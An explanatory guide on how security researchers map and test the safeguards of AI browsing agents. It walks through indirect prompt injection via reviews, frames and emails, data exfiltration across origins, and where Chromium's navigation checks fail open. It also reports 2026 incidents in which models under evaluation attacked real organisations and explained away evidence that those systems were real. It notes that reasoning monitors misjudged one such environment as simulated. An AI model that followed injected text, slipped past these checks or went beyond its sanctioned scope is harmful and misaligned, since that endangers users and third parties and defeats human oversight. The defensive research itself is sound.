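# How security researchers map and test the checks on AI browsing agents

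## How an AI agent drives a browser, and what can stop it

An agentic browser is a web browser, or a browser with an extension, in which an AI model can read pages and act on them for the user. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the model opens pages, clicks, scrolls and types until it finishes the task or something stops it. Many of these agents work in a browser where the user is already signed in to email, shopping and perhaps bank accounts, so a mistake or a successful attack can affect all of those accounts. Makers therefore build in checks, where the software can allow a proposed action, refuse it or refer it to the user. Security researchers look for these checks, which can sit at different points between the request and the click, and test whether they work.

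The products changed considerably during 2026, and older research often concerns versions that no longer exist. Google's Gemini in Chrome assistant includes an agent called auto browse. Google first limited it to its most expensive AI plans, but McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reported in December that subscribers to the cheaper plan in the United States and India had gained access. Anthropic makes an extension, Claude in Chrome, which some earlier papers call Claude for Chrome. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists it for all paid plans, with the side panel in Chrome still in beta. OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT Atlas, the browser it launched in October 2025. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9, 2026 as its last day and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome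 extension. That extension can now read open tabs and, with the right permissions, act on sites where the user has signed in, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. Perplexity still has Comet, a complete browser. Two users sued over alleged tracking in late November 2026, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, also counts Dia and Microsoft Edge among the browsers with agentic features.

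### One errand through the loop

In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) explains Google's agent with the example of a user who asks for a T-shirt. Other agents go through much the same steps.

The request goes to the planner, the model that reads the task and the page and proposes the next action. Researchers call the ordinary code around the planner the harness. It collects the content of the shop's page and sends it to the planner with the request.

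That content may be a screenshot, the page's markup, or the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025), who founded a company that makes such an agent, gives the example of a form's text field that took more than 100 lines of markup but only a few lines of accessibility tree. The tree leaves out visual cues, though, such as which of two overlapping windows is on top. Screenshots keep those cues, but models often miss small targets in them, such as the day cells of a calendar. Some agents use both the tree and screenshots.

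The planner outputs a proposed action, such as clicking element 1582 or typing "T-shirt" into field 39. A planner that works from screenshots may give screen coordinates instead. The proposal is only text until the harness carries it out in the browser, and many of the checks happen before that step. In Chrome, a second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. The critic receives metadata about the action but no raw page content, so text on the shop's page cannot influence it directly. If the critic rejects the action, the planner has to form another plan, and after repeated failures the planner can hand control back to the user.

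If the critic approves, the harness clicks and the shirt goes into the cart. The page has changed, so the harness reads it again and the loop repeats. In Parker's example, the loop ends at the payment page, where the agent asks the user to take over.

The planner needs context from earlier steps, so the harness keeps an interaction history of the user's instructions, what the agent observed and how it responded. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that data from one page can therefore remain available to the planner after the agent has moved to another site.

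### What browsers keep apart

Browsers assume that the sites a person visits do not trust one another. They tell sites apart by origin, the combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port number. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. Wang and colleagues give the example of a page on www.example.com loaded over http on the default port, 80. Another page in the same folder has the same origin, but the same page has a different origin if it is loaded over https, from example.com without the "www", or on port 8080.

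The same-origin policy stops content from one origin from reading or controlling content from another. When a script on page A asks for data that belongs to page B, the browser grants the request only if both pages have the same origin. The policy also covers frames, which a site uses to embed another site's content, such as an advertisement or a payment form. Site isolation reinforces the policy by running content from different sites in separate processes.

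These rules apply only to what scripts do on their own. A user who copies an address from one tab and pastes it into another doesn't break them, because the user chose to move the data.

### How an agent carries data across

An agent acts with the user's access, so it can read the user's bank page and type into a forum just as the user can. The same-origin policy doesn't block either action because it restricts scripts on web pages, and the agent isn't acting through one.

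An agent can move data from one origin to another even when there is no attacker. Suppose a page contains a frame from another origin, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box outside the frame. If the agent summarises everything in view, it will write the framed site's data into the surrounding page. Wang and colleagues call this a passive violation of the same-origin policy. They tested five agentic browsers and six underlying models, mostly on synthetic pages, and found that data frequently crossed between origins, both in ordinary use and under attack.

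An attacker can make matters worse with indirect prompt injection, which is text in a page or other outside content that the model treats as an instruction. In the T-shirt errand, this text could be in a customer's review. The planner receives the review along with the user's request and can't reliably tell which one carries the user's authority. If the agent follows the review's instructions, it becomes what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that uses one party's authority to serve another. The review can't send data anywhere by itself, but the agent can, and it has the user's logins and perhaps the last few pages in its history.

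Attackers have plenty of places to put such text. Iqbal cites a measurement that found third parties on 92% of web pages. Many sites also publish what their visitors write.

### Why blocking scripts does not help

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main defences that websites and browsers use against injected code and explains why they do not work for AI browsing agents.

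A Content Security Policy limits the sources from which a page may load scripts and other resources, but it does not block an injection in a comment, which loads no script. Filters against cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone plants code in another site's page, remove script from what visitors post and leave plain English sentences unchanged. The same-origin policy restricts a page's scripts, but the agent is designed to move between sites. Browsers also protect cookies and stored passwords from theft, but an agent in the user's own browser is already using the user's session and does not need to steal it. The sandbox that keeps web pages away from local files does not restrict an agent that runs with its own file access.

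Iqbal adds that some browser protections depend on a person who performs the actions and sees the page. Browsers let a page open a pop-up only after the user has clicked, ask the user before a site may turn on the camera, and show the site's address at the top of the window. When an agent drives the browser, the agent does the clicking instead of a person.

Shapira and colleagues backed the argument with experiments. They built a small travel site, posted comments with hidden aims (in text or in images), and gave four agents harmless jobs such as summarising a page. Using different comments on different agents, they got an agent to join a video call with the camera on, to reveal and send away a password that the browser had filled in, to upload a local file, and to post on social media from a test account. In further tests of one agent, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model,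 most attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would comply. The reasoning about browser protections does not depend on the rates, because even if a model complies only once, there is no script for a filter to catch.

### Three designs

How much harm a misled model can do depends on what its maker has connected it to. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) compares seven products, and the comparison suggests that they fall roughly into three designs.

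The most restrictive design gives the assistant a fixed extract of the page. The browser inserts the extract into a set prompt and shows the user the answer. In the simplest version, the assistant can say which T-shirts come in blue, but the user has to make the purchase. An injection can still distort the answer, but the model has few ways to act on the injected instructions. A tester would mainly want to know what the extract contains and whether it includes content from frames.

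An extension gets its powers from permissions that the user grants at installation. Anthropic lists fifteen for Claude in Chrome. The "scripting" permission lets the extension read the text of pages; "debugger" lets it click, type and take screenshots; and "tabs" lets it open, close and switch between tabs. Anthropic says "webNavigation" lets Claude intervene on high-risk sites, so not every permission is there to extend what the agent can do.

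Other agents operate the browser as a person would, looking at the page, clicking, typing and moving from site to site. Chrome's auto browse and Comet work this way. These categories overlap, since Claude in Chrome is an extension that also clicks and types, but testers can use them to decide whether to look for limits in the extract, the granted permissions or the checks on each action.

Agents also differ in whose browser they use. Shapira and colleagues distinguish agents that work in the user's own browser and inherit its logins, those that start a clean browser on the user's machine, and those that run in a remote one. A remote browser may still hold logins. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes one in which OpenAI saves cookies so the agent can return to a session where the user signed in earlier.

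### Five kinds of check

Some checks limit what the model can see. In Parker's design for Chrome, the browser withholds frames whose origin is unrelated to the task, so an agent shopping for a T-shirt would never receive the text of an unrelated advertisement in a frame. (The first release had a simpler version, which tracked only the origins where the agent may act.) Other checks hide passwords. Claude in Chrome can have the password manager 1Password fill in a login without showing it to the model, and OpenAI's cloud browser has a sign-in form that bypasses the model. Hiding frames doesn't block text that an outside company's script writes straight into the shop's own page, because the browser treats that text as the shop's. Iqbal crawled 1,270 real pages and found that browsers attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. A filter that sorts by frame will let all of those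 through.

Other checks, called navigation gates, decide which addresses the agent may visit. Chrome checks whether new origins are relevant to the task. Companies that use Claude in Chrome can set an allowlist of permitted sites or a blocklist of forbidden ones. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a prompt before each new website, and OpenAI's developer documentation for its Chrome extension describes that prompt as based on the host. A host is coarser than an origin because it leaves out the scheme and port, so a tester should note which one a gate compares.

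Once the agent is on a permitted site, further checks control what it may do there. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions the agent may not take whatever the user has allowed, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files. Under those rules, the agent can add the T-shirt to the cart, but the user has to pay for it. Chrome's critic instead checks each action against the task, so it may allow a click in one task and block the same click in another.

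User consent is a fourth kind of check. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites, before it signs in with a stored password, and before purchases, messages and other consequential steps. Claude in Chrome has three modes: the user approves each action, an automatic review handles most approvals, or all approvals are skipped. According to the guide, Claude "doesn't pause to ask" in the last mode, yet entering potentially sensitive information requires explicit permission in every mode. These statements seem to conflict, and only a test can show which one is true of the product.

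An agent may also act without asking for consent. Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart store. In some runs, it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. Shapira and colleagues found it much harder to get OpenAI's Operator, an earlier agent, to post a comment without confirmation, until the user's own request included an instruction to handle the whole job alone.

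The last kind detects trouble after the fact. Chrome shows a log of each step while the agent works, and Shapira and colleagues recommend recording sensitive actions such as file access and posts for later review, but a log cannot undo an action such as a purchase. Chrome's classifier for prompt injection is a borderline case because it examines each page while the planner is already working on it. It cannot keep the text from the planner, but it can still block the resulting action if it detects the injection in time.

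### Checks in code and checks in a model

Any of these checks can be deterministic or model-based. A deterministic check is written in code and gives the same verdict for the same input and state. Chrome's confirmation for sensitive sites is deterministic because the browser compares the address with a list. A model-based check relies on a model's verdict, which can vary between runs or be wrong. Chrome's critic and injection classifier are model-based, as is the automatic review in Claude in Chrome. Parker's wording reflects this difference. The agent "will require" confirmation before it opens a listed site, but it "will try to pause" before a purchase.

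Vardanyan and Iqbal both want the important limits enforced in code, because text on a web page cannot override them there. But code cannot determine what the user wants, so a rule against all purchases blocks the user's T-shirt order as well as the attacker's order. Iqbal's prototype, INTACT, has the model consider one page element at a time, uses code to confine each action to what that element can do, and asks the user to approve any action on third-party content. Only 12.8% of injected attacks got past its planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner, and those that did led, at worst, to a request for the user's consent. The restrictions disrupted 3.7% of tasks. INTACT is a large improvement, but stopping the remaining attacks depends on the user reading the request before agreeing to it.

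Many real checks combine a model's judgement with enforcement in code. In Chrome, a model judges which origins are relevant, and the browser enforces the resulting list, including any mistakes. Another research defence, Untrusted Content Masking, hides regions of a page that the site's owner or a model has labelled as untrusted. Iqbal reports that no attack succeeded when the labels were correct. One wrong label raised the attack success rate (the share of test runs that ended in the defined harm) to 6%, close to the 8% for a defence that relied on prompting alone.

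For some checks, the maker has not published whether code or a model enforces them. Anthropic's guide, for example, lists purchases as prohibited but does not specify which enforces the ban, and a single refusal in a test could come from either.

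## Setting the scope and building a safe test environment

Whether an agent's click counts as a security failure depends on who caused it. A click the user asked for is fine, but the same click may be a serious failure if a stranger's advertisement caused it. Researchers therefore write a threat model before testing. It sets out what the attacker controls, what the product should protect and what the user does.

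### What the attacker controls

Parker names malicious sites, third-party content in frames and user reviews as places where an injection can appear. Testers should also consider email and installed extensions. Each of these places gives the attacker different capabilities.

| Position | What the attacker can do | What the attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A whole site | Write any text, build forms that submit themselves, embed other sites in frames, read the server's logs | Control over the user's other sites |
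| An advertisement frame | Do the same inside the frame | Control over the surrounding page |
| A comment or review | Post text and perhaps images | Scripts, forms and the site's logs |
| An email | Put text in the user's mailbox without the user visiting a page | Control over whether the agent opens it |
| An installed extension | Use every permission the user granted | A way in, until the user installs it |

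Whether an attack works can depend on what the attacker controls. A commenter who gets the agent to read a secret still needs a way to collect it, such as a public reply or a visit to an address the commenter owns. The owner of a frame already has a server to receive it.

An attacker who controls a whole site is also limited. In one attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe, a malicious page embeds a bank's page in a frame and gets the agent to copy its contents. This works only if the bank allows other sites to frame its pages and the cookie rules let the framed page recognise the user. A tester who builds a stand-in bank that meets both conditions is assuming that the same holds for real banks, and the threat model should state that assumption. The reverse attack, in which an advertisement frame takes content from the page around it, doesn't depend on these conditions because the user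 opened the sensitive page directly.

It is also realistic to assume an attacker who controls a browser extension. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a flaw in Chrome's Gemini feature that a malicious extension could exploit, and Google fixed it in early January 2026. Even so, a maker may not count such attacks as vulnerabilities.

### What to protect, and what the user does

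Google gives unwanted financial transactions and leaks of sensitive data as examples of harm. Roesner and Kohlbrenner add action forgery, in which content from one origin makes the agent act on another, and memory poisoning, in which a page plants something in the agent's chat history that can affect later conversations. The tester needs a server log as evidence of a leak, a changed page or account for forgery, and a later conversation for poisoning.

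Assumptions about the user are easy to overlook. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simplest injection test, the user asked the agent to take whatever actions the page specified. This tests whether an agent responds to instructions in a page at all, which was their aim, but a user who asks for a summary hasn't asked the agent to follow those instructions. Their demonstration of action forgery on Claude for Chrome also required the user to answer yes when the agent asked for confirmation.

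Such details affect how a maker judges a report. Under the March 2025 version of the *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google paid researchers less for bugs that needed user interaction, and might pay nothing for those that needed a series of implausible user steps.

### From a worry to a testable sentence

Suppose a researcher worries that a bad advertisement could use the agent to steal a user's data. To test this, the researcher has to replace each vague part of that worry with something observable.

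The attacker becomes the owner of domain B, who controls a frame on a page at domain A and the server behind the frame, but cannot change the rest of the page. The data becomes an invented customer number, which A shows only to a signed-in user. The user signs in to A, opens the page, asks the agent to summarise it and approves nothing further. The theft becomes the arrival of the customer number at B's server. Put together, this gives:

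> When a signed-in user asks the agent to summarise a page on domain A that contains a frame from domain B, the customer number on A's page never reaches B's server.

This sentence is an invariant, a statement that must stay true in every test. The agent may read the customer number, because the user asked for a summary of the page that contains it. The agent violates the invariant only if the number reaches B, whether in a form field or as part of an address the agent opens.

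Changing one phrase changes the test. For example, if the user asks the agent to fill in B's form, some data should reach B, so the researcher has to specify which data the user meant to send.

### Whose permission a test needs

A bounty's scope lists the products and flaws that the maker wants researchers to report. The March 2025 Chrome rules covered security bugs in the Stable, Beta and Dev releases, and generally included features that were still switched off by default. A separate programme covered bugs in Google's own servers. An agent can combine browser code on the user's computer with a model on a server, so a tester may need to read both sets of rules.

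Google also required researchers to target only their own computers, never try to access anyone else's data, and do nothing disruptive or damaging to other users or to Google. Google has since revised the programme. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reported new reward amounts and categories in 2026, so a tester should read the live page and keep a dated copy with the results.

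A safe-harbour clause is an organisation's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules. An offer to pay for bugs is not such a promise, so the tester should look for explicit wording that covers the AI feature as well as the browser. The tester also accepts a separate contract, the product's terms of use, when opening an account. These terms may forbid automated use or attempts to get around safeguards, and a clear safe-harbour clause will state what happens if the two conflict.

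Makers can set extra conditions for testers with special access. On August 31, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to rules on isolation, scope and monitoring (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The rules do not apply to customers who use its ordinary safeguarded models, but anyone planning a test can use them as a checklist. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would review how it agrees the same matters with outside testers, including how credentials are handled and the conditions for stopping.

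None of these documents covers the other sites an agent visits. The maker can waive its own claims, but it cannot give permission on behalf of a shop, a forum or an email provider. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had this problem in July 2026. Its testers had permission from AI developers to switch off some of their models' filters, but the models then used GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, GitHub confirmed that some of those actions broke its terms of service.

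For the same reason, a researcher shouldn't post a test injection in the reviews of a real shop, even if the browser maker's bounty covers injection. The shop has not agreed to the test, and other customers' agents could read the review. Roesner and Kohlbrenner ran their experiments on websites they built themselves. They visited real sites only during their initial exploration, and chose public ones with nothing sensitive on them, such as news sites.

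### Test sites, accounts and invented secrets

The basic environment needs two domains that the tester owns, so that a test can show whether data crosses between origins. Owning both domains also lets the tester read the server logs for each. Roesner and Kohlbrenner have published their test pages for other researchers to reuse, with placeholders for the two domain names.

The tester should create new accounts for the agent and the test sites and use them in a new browser profile with no synchronised passwords, payment cards or browsing history. Some products need a paid plan, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner paid for four of the services they tested.

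The accounts and pages then need canary data, which are invented secrets whose leak harms nobody. Roesner and Kohlbrenner invented a person called Alice and made pages that list animals she likes. The animal appears in plain view on one page, in a hidden part of a second, and far enough down a third that a person would have to scroll. One of these pages also shows pigs to visitors with a certain cookie and cows to everyone else. The tester asks the agent which animals Alice likes, and the answer shows which parts the agent read and whether it saw the personalised version.

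A model that summarizes a page in its own words is likely to keep simple facts like these, but it may drop a long random code. However, a model could guess a common animal, so an invented surname or customer number is better evidence in a test of data theft.

Each page and each run should have its own canary data, because if two tests share a secret, the tester may not be able to tell which one it leaked from. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that ChatGPT Atlas could bring in content from another tab through its memory of earlier chats. They opened a new chat when they repeated a failed attempt. Clearing the product's saved memory as well gives a cleaner start.

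The tester also needs to record the date and time, the versions of the browser and any extension, the operating system, the model, the mode and the permissions granted. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, for instance, tested Claude for Chrome in its "Act without asking" mode, so their results may not hold for the mode in which the user approves each step.

Products can also change during a study. Google introduced auto browse while Roesner and Kohlbrenner were testing Chrome. In their early trials, ChatGPT without its agent mode sometimes included text from frames, but in the main experiment it consistently left that text out. The researchers suspect the model's guardrails were responsible, but an unannounced update could produce the same change. A dated record of each run helps narrow down the cause.

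### How tests reached real organisations in 2026

Choosing accounts and pages carefully does not help if the agent can leave the test environment. In 2026, several organisations discovered that AI models under evaluation had acted against real companies and people. The models were doing hacking exercises without some of the safeguards that developers add to released products, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a shopping agent would do. But someone testing a browsing agent could easily make the same set-up mistakes.

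Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations for AI developers, ran exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, bringing the total to seven runs.

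The main fault was an open internet connection. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew it. The false statement gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first blamed the incidents mostly on operational failures like this one. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

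The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an exercise whose instructions gave a fictional company's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it. The name matched a real domain that Irregular had missed in its initial check. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real domain even though they had the correct internal addresses.

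Irregular now recommends checking domain names again before each run, since people constantly register new ones. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that this would help only if the domain became relevant after Irregular designed the test. Irregular's post doesn't make clear whether that happened or whether the first check was inadequate. The Record also pointed out that the affected organisations never consented to being targets, and that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection law.

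No one stopped the runs in time, either. Anthropic acknowledged that live monitoring of the logs would have helped expose the problem sooner, and it found the January incident only in August. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Even at 1 in 10,000, a pilot of 100 runs would have had only about a 1% chance of revealing the problem. A direct test of the network connection could have found the problem before the first run.

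AISI's case was different because it had deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools. According to OpenAI's account, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible without going out of scope, but agents also went out of scope in runs where they had what they needed.

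One agent left accounts and files on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the runs were no longer independent. A comment or email left over from an earlier run can cause the same problem in tests of browsing agents, so testers should reset the test sites and mailboxes between runs.

### Checking containment before the first run

Anthropic's rules for outside testers begin with no internet access except a connection to the model. A released agentic browser usually needs more access, because it has to reach the test domains and the maker's servers, which may handle sign-in and updates as well as the model. The tester can put those addresses on an allowlist and block everything else with a firewall or proxy on a separate machine, where the agent can't change the settings. The browser's own list of permitted sites isn't enough, because it is part of the product under test.

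A firewall on the tester's network can't contain an agent whose browser runs on the maker's servers, as OpenAI's cloud browser does. The tester then has to rely on clean accounts, harmless tasks and whatever limits the product offers. These measures contain the agent less well than a firewall would, so some tests may not be safe to run.

To check the firewall, the tester can set up a third domain of their own and leave it off the allowlist. The tester first tries to open it from the test machine without the agent, then asks the agent to open it. Both attempts should fail, and the domain's log should stay empty. If the log shows a visit from the maker's servers, the agent has a route to the web that the firewall does not cover. For evaluations of its unreleased models, Anthropic also wants the model to look for weaknesses in the test environment and try to get out, under close human supervision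 and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The company wants testers to verify the configuration before each of these evaluations, because it may have changed since the last one.

The tester should also complete the task by hand, using only the permitted addresses, to check that it's possible. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible. If the payment page of a test shop doesn't load, for example, the agent may look for another shop. A real brand name adds to the risk, because an agent that can't finish an order at a fake Walmart store, like the one in the test that Iqbal recounts, might try the real one.

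Anthropic wants every prompt to state what is in and out of scope, and to phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left the connection open, whereas a statement that there is no internet would be false. In a test of prompt injection, though, the instruction could affect the result by making the agent more cautious about the page than it would be for ordinary users, who don't add warnings when they ask for a summary. A tester who leaves the instruction out relies more on the firewall, and one who includes it should report that.

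Finally, the tester needs written rules for stopping. A run should end if the agent requests an address outside the allowlist, if a real person's data appears, or if the agent tries to create an account, send a message or spend money when the test doesn't call for it. Someone with the authority to end the run should be watching, but the network rule should also work automatically. AISI stopped all its runs within about an hour of an alert about unusual traffic on July 28, but the unsanctioned activity had started on July 25.

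A rule that compares addresses with a list is a more reliable alarm than a second model that reads the agent's reasoning, because the rule does not depend on that reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read the agent's reasoning on its own incidents, they would have missed the incident that most worried the company, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The tester can check the stop beforehand by confirming that an attempt to open the third domain ends the run and alerts the person on watch.

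## Mapping the checks from source code and documentation

Researchers can learn a lot about an agent's checks by reading its documentation and source code before they run any tests. Chrome is a good example because Google has published the design of its agent, and most of the browser's code is public through Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome. The published design explains the purpose of each check. The code shows the order in which the checks run and what happens when one is inconclusive. But even together, the design and code don't prove that a check is turned on in a user's installed copy of Chrome.

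### The design Google published

Parker treats the planner as inherently vulnerable to injection because it has to read web pages. Google has trained it on known attacks and uses spotlighting, a technique that steers the model to follow instructions from the user and the system over anything written on the page. The other checks matter most when the planner follows instructions on the page anyway.

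The User Alignment Critic receives metadata about each proposed action but no page text, so a page can't influence it directly. A page could still influence it indirectly in principle, because the planner reads the page and then writes the proposal that the metadata describes. Parker doesn't list the metadata fields. If they include the text that the planner proposes to type, wording from a page could reach the critic, so a tester would want to know which fields it receives.

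Agent Origin Sets limit where the agent can read and act during a session. Gemini may read a read-only origin, and it may also click and type on a read-writable one. In Parker's example, an agent that collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a shopping cart on another site would need write access only to the shop. A gating function decides whether each origin the planner proposes is relevant to the task. Like the critic, it is not exposed to untrusted web content. The planner can use a page that the user has shared, but it can't add new origins without the gating function's approval. Google also sorts calls to tools outside the web into reads and writes.

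In this design, data from the sites in a task can go only to writable origins. That would stop the agent from pasting the recipe into an unrelated forum, but not from typing what it read at one shop into a form at another if the task made both shops writable. A tester should work out which origins a task makes writable before counting a transfer between them as a failure.

The first release didn't track read-only origins. If an early version of auto browse repeated text from an unrelated advertisement frame, it didn't match the published design, but it may still have worked as Google built it to.

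### Ways to reach a page

A navigation gate has to cover every route to a page, so the next step is to list those routes. Parker describes some, and others are visible in the code.

- The planner writes an address.
- The agent clicks a link, so the address comes from the page.
- The page moves to a new address by itself, for instance through a script.
- A server redirects the browser to a different address.
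- A click opens a new tab.
- Chrome prerenders a page, which means it loads the page in the background before anyone opens it.
- The user takes over from the agent and goes somewhere by hand.
- The task starts on a page that is already open, so no navigation happens at all.

When the planner proposes an origin that isn't in the readable set, a variant of the critic checks whether the origin is relevant before Chrome opens it. The same critic checks new origins when a page navigates to one on its own.

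Chrome has an extra deterministic check that restricts model-generated addresses to known, public ones, because an address can carry data. If the planner has just read a customer number, it could put the number into an address on an attacker's server, which would receive it as soon as the agent opened the page. Parker doesn't define "known" or "public", or explain how Chrome treats an address that the planner copies from a page, so both are open questions for testers.

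Clicks and redirects go through a navigation throttle, Chromium's mechanism for holding or cancelling a page load. The agent has its own throttle, declared in *actor_navigation_throttle.h* (Chromium, 2025), with functions that run when a request starts, when a server redirects it and when the response arrives. A comment in the file gives the example of the agent clicking a link to a blocked site. Without the redirect function, the throttle might allow a link based on its address without checking where the browser ends up.

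The throttle covers tabs that the agent controls. Whether it still applies while the user has taken over is a question for a test.

Only one of Chrome's confirmations, the one for sensitive sites, depends on where the agent is going. The others appear at the moment of the action, whichever site the agent is on. A map that covers only navigation will therefore miss several of the checks users care about most.

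### The site policy, in the order it runs

Chromium's developers call the agent the "actor" and Gemini in Chrome "Glic", so those are the terms to search for in the code. A good place to start is *site_policy.cc*, which determines whether the agent may act on a page. The version described here is revision 79f7967.

Chromium (2025) begins with the state of the tab. The code refuses if the tab shows an error page. It also refuses if Safe Browsing, Chrome's service for warning users about dangerous sites, has a warning waiting. Chrome sometimes delays such a warning until someone interacts with the page, and the agent must not be the one to do so. The code then looks at the address:

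1. If the page is blank or comes from the user's own computer, the agent may act.
2. If the scheme isn't https, or the host is a numeric IP address, the agent may not act.
3. If the allow list is on, the code compares the host with two lists, one of which includes subdomains while the other needs an exact match. A match on either means the agent may act. A further setting refuses every address that matches neither.
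4. If the blocklist service is available and on, the code asks it about the address. Only an explicit yes lets the agent act.
5. In every remaining case, the agent may not act.

The developers labelled the last step "Fail closed". A check that can't reach a verdict fails closed if it blocks the action and fails open if it allows it.

An address on the allow list never reaches the blocklist service, so an address wrongly included in the list is allowed even if the service would have blocked it. The list checks compare only hosts. Once an address has passed the scheme test, a page on port 8443 gets the same result as one on the default port of the same host, although the same-origin policy treats them as separate origins.

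### Four sample addresses

Researchers can quickly check their understanding of the code by tracing a few harmless addresses through it by hand. The samples here are `http://localhost`, `http://example.com`, `https://192.0.2.10`, and `https://shop.example.com`. Standards bodies have reserved example.com and 192.0.2.10 for documentation.

The agent may act on localhost, even over plain http, because the code checks for local pages before it checks the scheme. A test page on localhost passes at that first step and never reaches the allow list or the blocklist service, so testers can't learn from a successful click there how those checks treat ordinary sites.

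The code refuses http://example.com because of its scheme and https://192.0.2.10 because its host is an IP address. It logs "Wrong scheme" in both cases, so a tester who copied the reason from the log would report the wrong cause for the IP address.

Whether the agent can act on shop.example.com depends on the settings. If the allow list is off, the code follows the blocklist service's result, or blocks the agent if the service is missing. If the allow list is on, an entry for example.com lets the agent act when that entry is on the list that includes subdomains. The same entry on the exact list doesn't match shop.example.com, so the code either blocks the agent or checks the blocklist service, depending on whether it allows only listed addresses.

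A later version of the file's header, which declares the functions and what they need, changes one of these answers. In that version, the calling code can allow insecure http addresses, so the second sample can now pass (Chromium, 2025). The developers explain in a comment that sites often have http links that the browser will upgrade to https, and that refusing them before the upgrade would be too disruptive. The agent might then reach a page that stays on http, and the header doesn't show whether it could click there.

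The later header also has a set of allowed origins for which the check on the current tab skips the blocklist service. A tester who finds such an exemption should trace how origins get into the set, because once an origin is in it, the service no longer protects the user from that origin.

### The navigation gate in June 2026

By June 2026 the site policy was one part of a longer sequence. In *execution_engine.cc*, the file that carries out the agent's actions, Chromium (2025) takes a navigation through these steps:

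1. If the user's company has a policy that explicitly allows or blocks the address, the policy decides.
2. Otherwise, a static safety list can allow or block the move from the current address to the new one.
3. If neither has an answer and both pages have the same origin, the agent may go.
4. If the origins differ, the code checks whether the destination is sensitive, unless the user has already approved that origin. For a sensitive site, it prompts the user or refuses.
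5. If the site isn't sensitive and the origin is already familiar from the task, the agent may go.
6. For an origin that is new, the code lets the agent through, prompts the user or asks Google's server, depending on the settings.

The gate applies only to whole-page navigations. A frame that loads a new address inside the page doesn't go through it, so a tester would have to find out separately what, if anything, controls frames.

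If the company explicitly allows a site, the sequence ends at step 1, before the safety list and the sensitive-site check. But the engine also checks the safety list before many actions on an open page. Suppose the company allows a site that Google's list blocks from every starting point. As written, the code would let the agent open the site but not click on it. A tester who tried only the click might wrongly conclude that the agent couldn't open the site.

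A user's approval lasts for the rest of the task. The engine stores the origins the user has approved, and Chromium's class diagram shows that every task has its own engine. A researcher who wants to see the same prompt again has to start a new task.

The engine also guards against a page that changes between the check and the click. It records the origin it checked, compares it with the page's current origin once the verdict arrives, and abandons the action if the two differ.

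#### When a check has no answer

The steps differ in how they handle a missing verdict. If the code can't start the sensitive-site check, it fails open, continuing as though the site weren't sensitive. The older site policy refuses when its blocklist service is missing. The effect of failing open may be small in practice, because another check can still stop the agent before it clicks, but the agent will already have loaded the page.

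The prompts fail closed, meaning the engine refuses the navigation if nothing connected can show the prompt or if an error comes back instead of an answer. The engine also refuses when Chrome is prerendering a page, rather than interrupt the user about something they haven't opened. The file sets no time limit on a reply from the user or the server, so the navigation waits until one arrives, unless code elsewhere ends it.

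### Why code is not proof of enforcement

Many of these steps depend on switches. *actor_features.cc* holds their default values, and comments in *actor_features.h* explain most of the switches. The table gives the June 2026 defaults from Chromium (2025) and the switches' effects, as defined there and in the engine's code.

| Switch | When on | When off | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation gating | The steps above run | The steps above don't run | On |
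| Prompt for sensitive sites | The user decides | The agent can't go there | On |
| Confirm new origins | The server or the user must agree | New origins pass | Off |
| Ask the user about new origins | The user decides | Google's server decides | Off |
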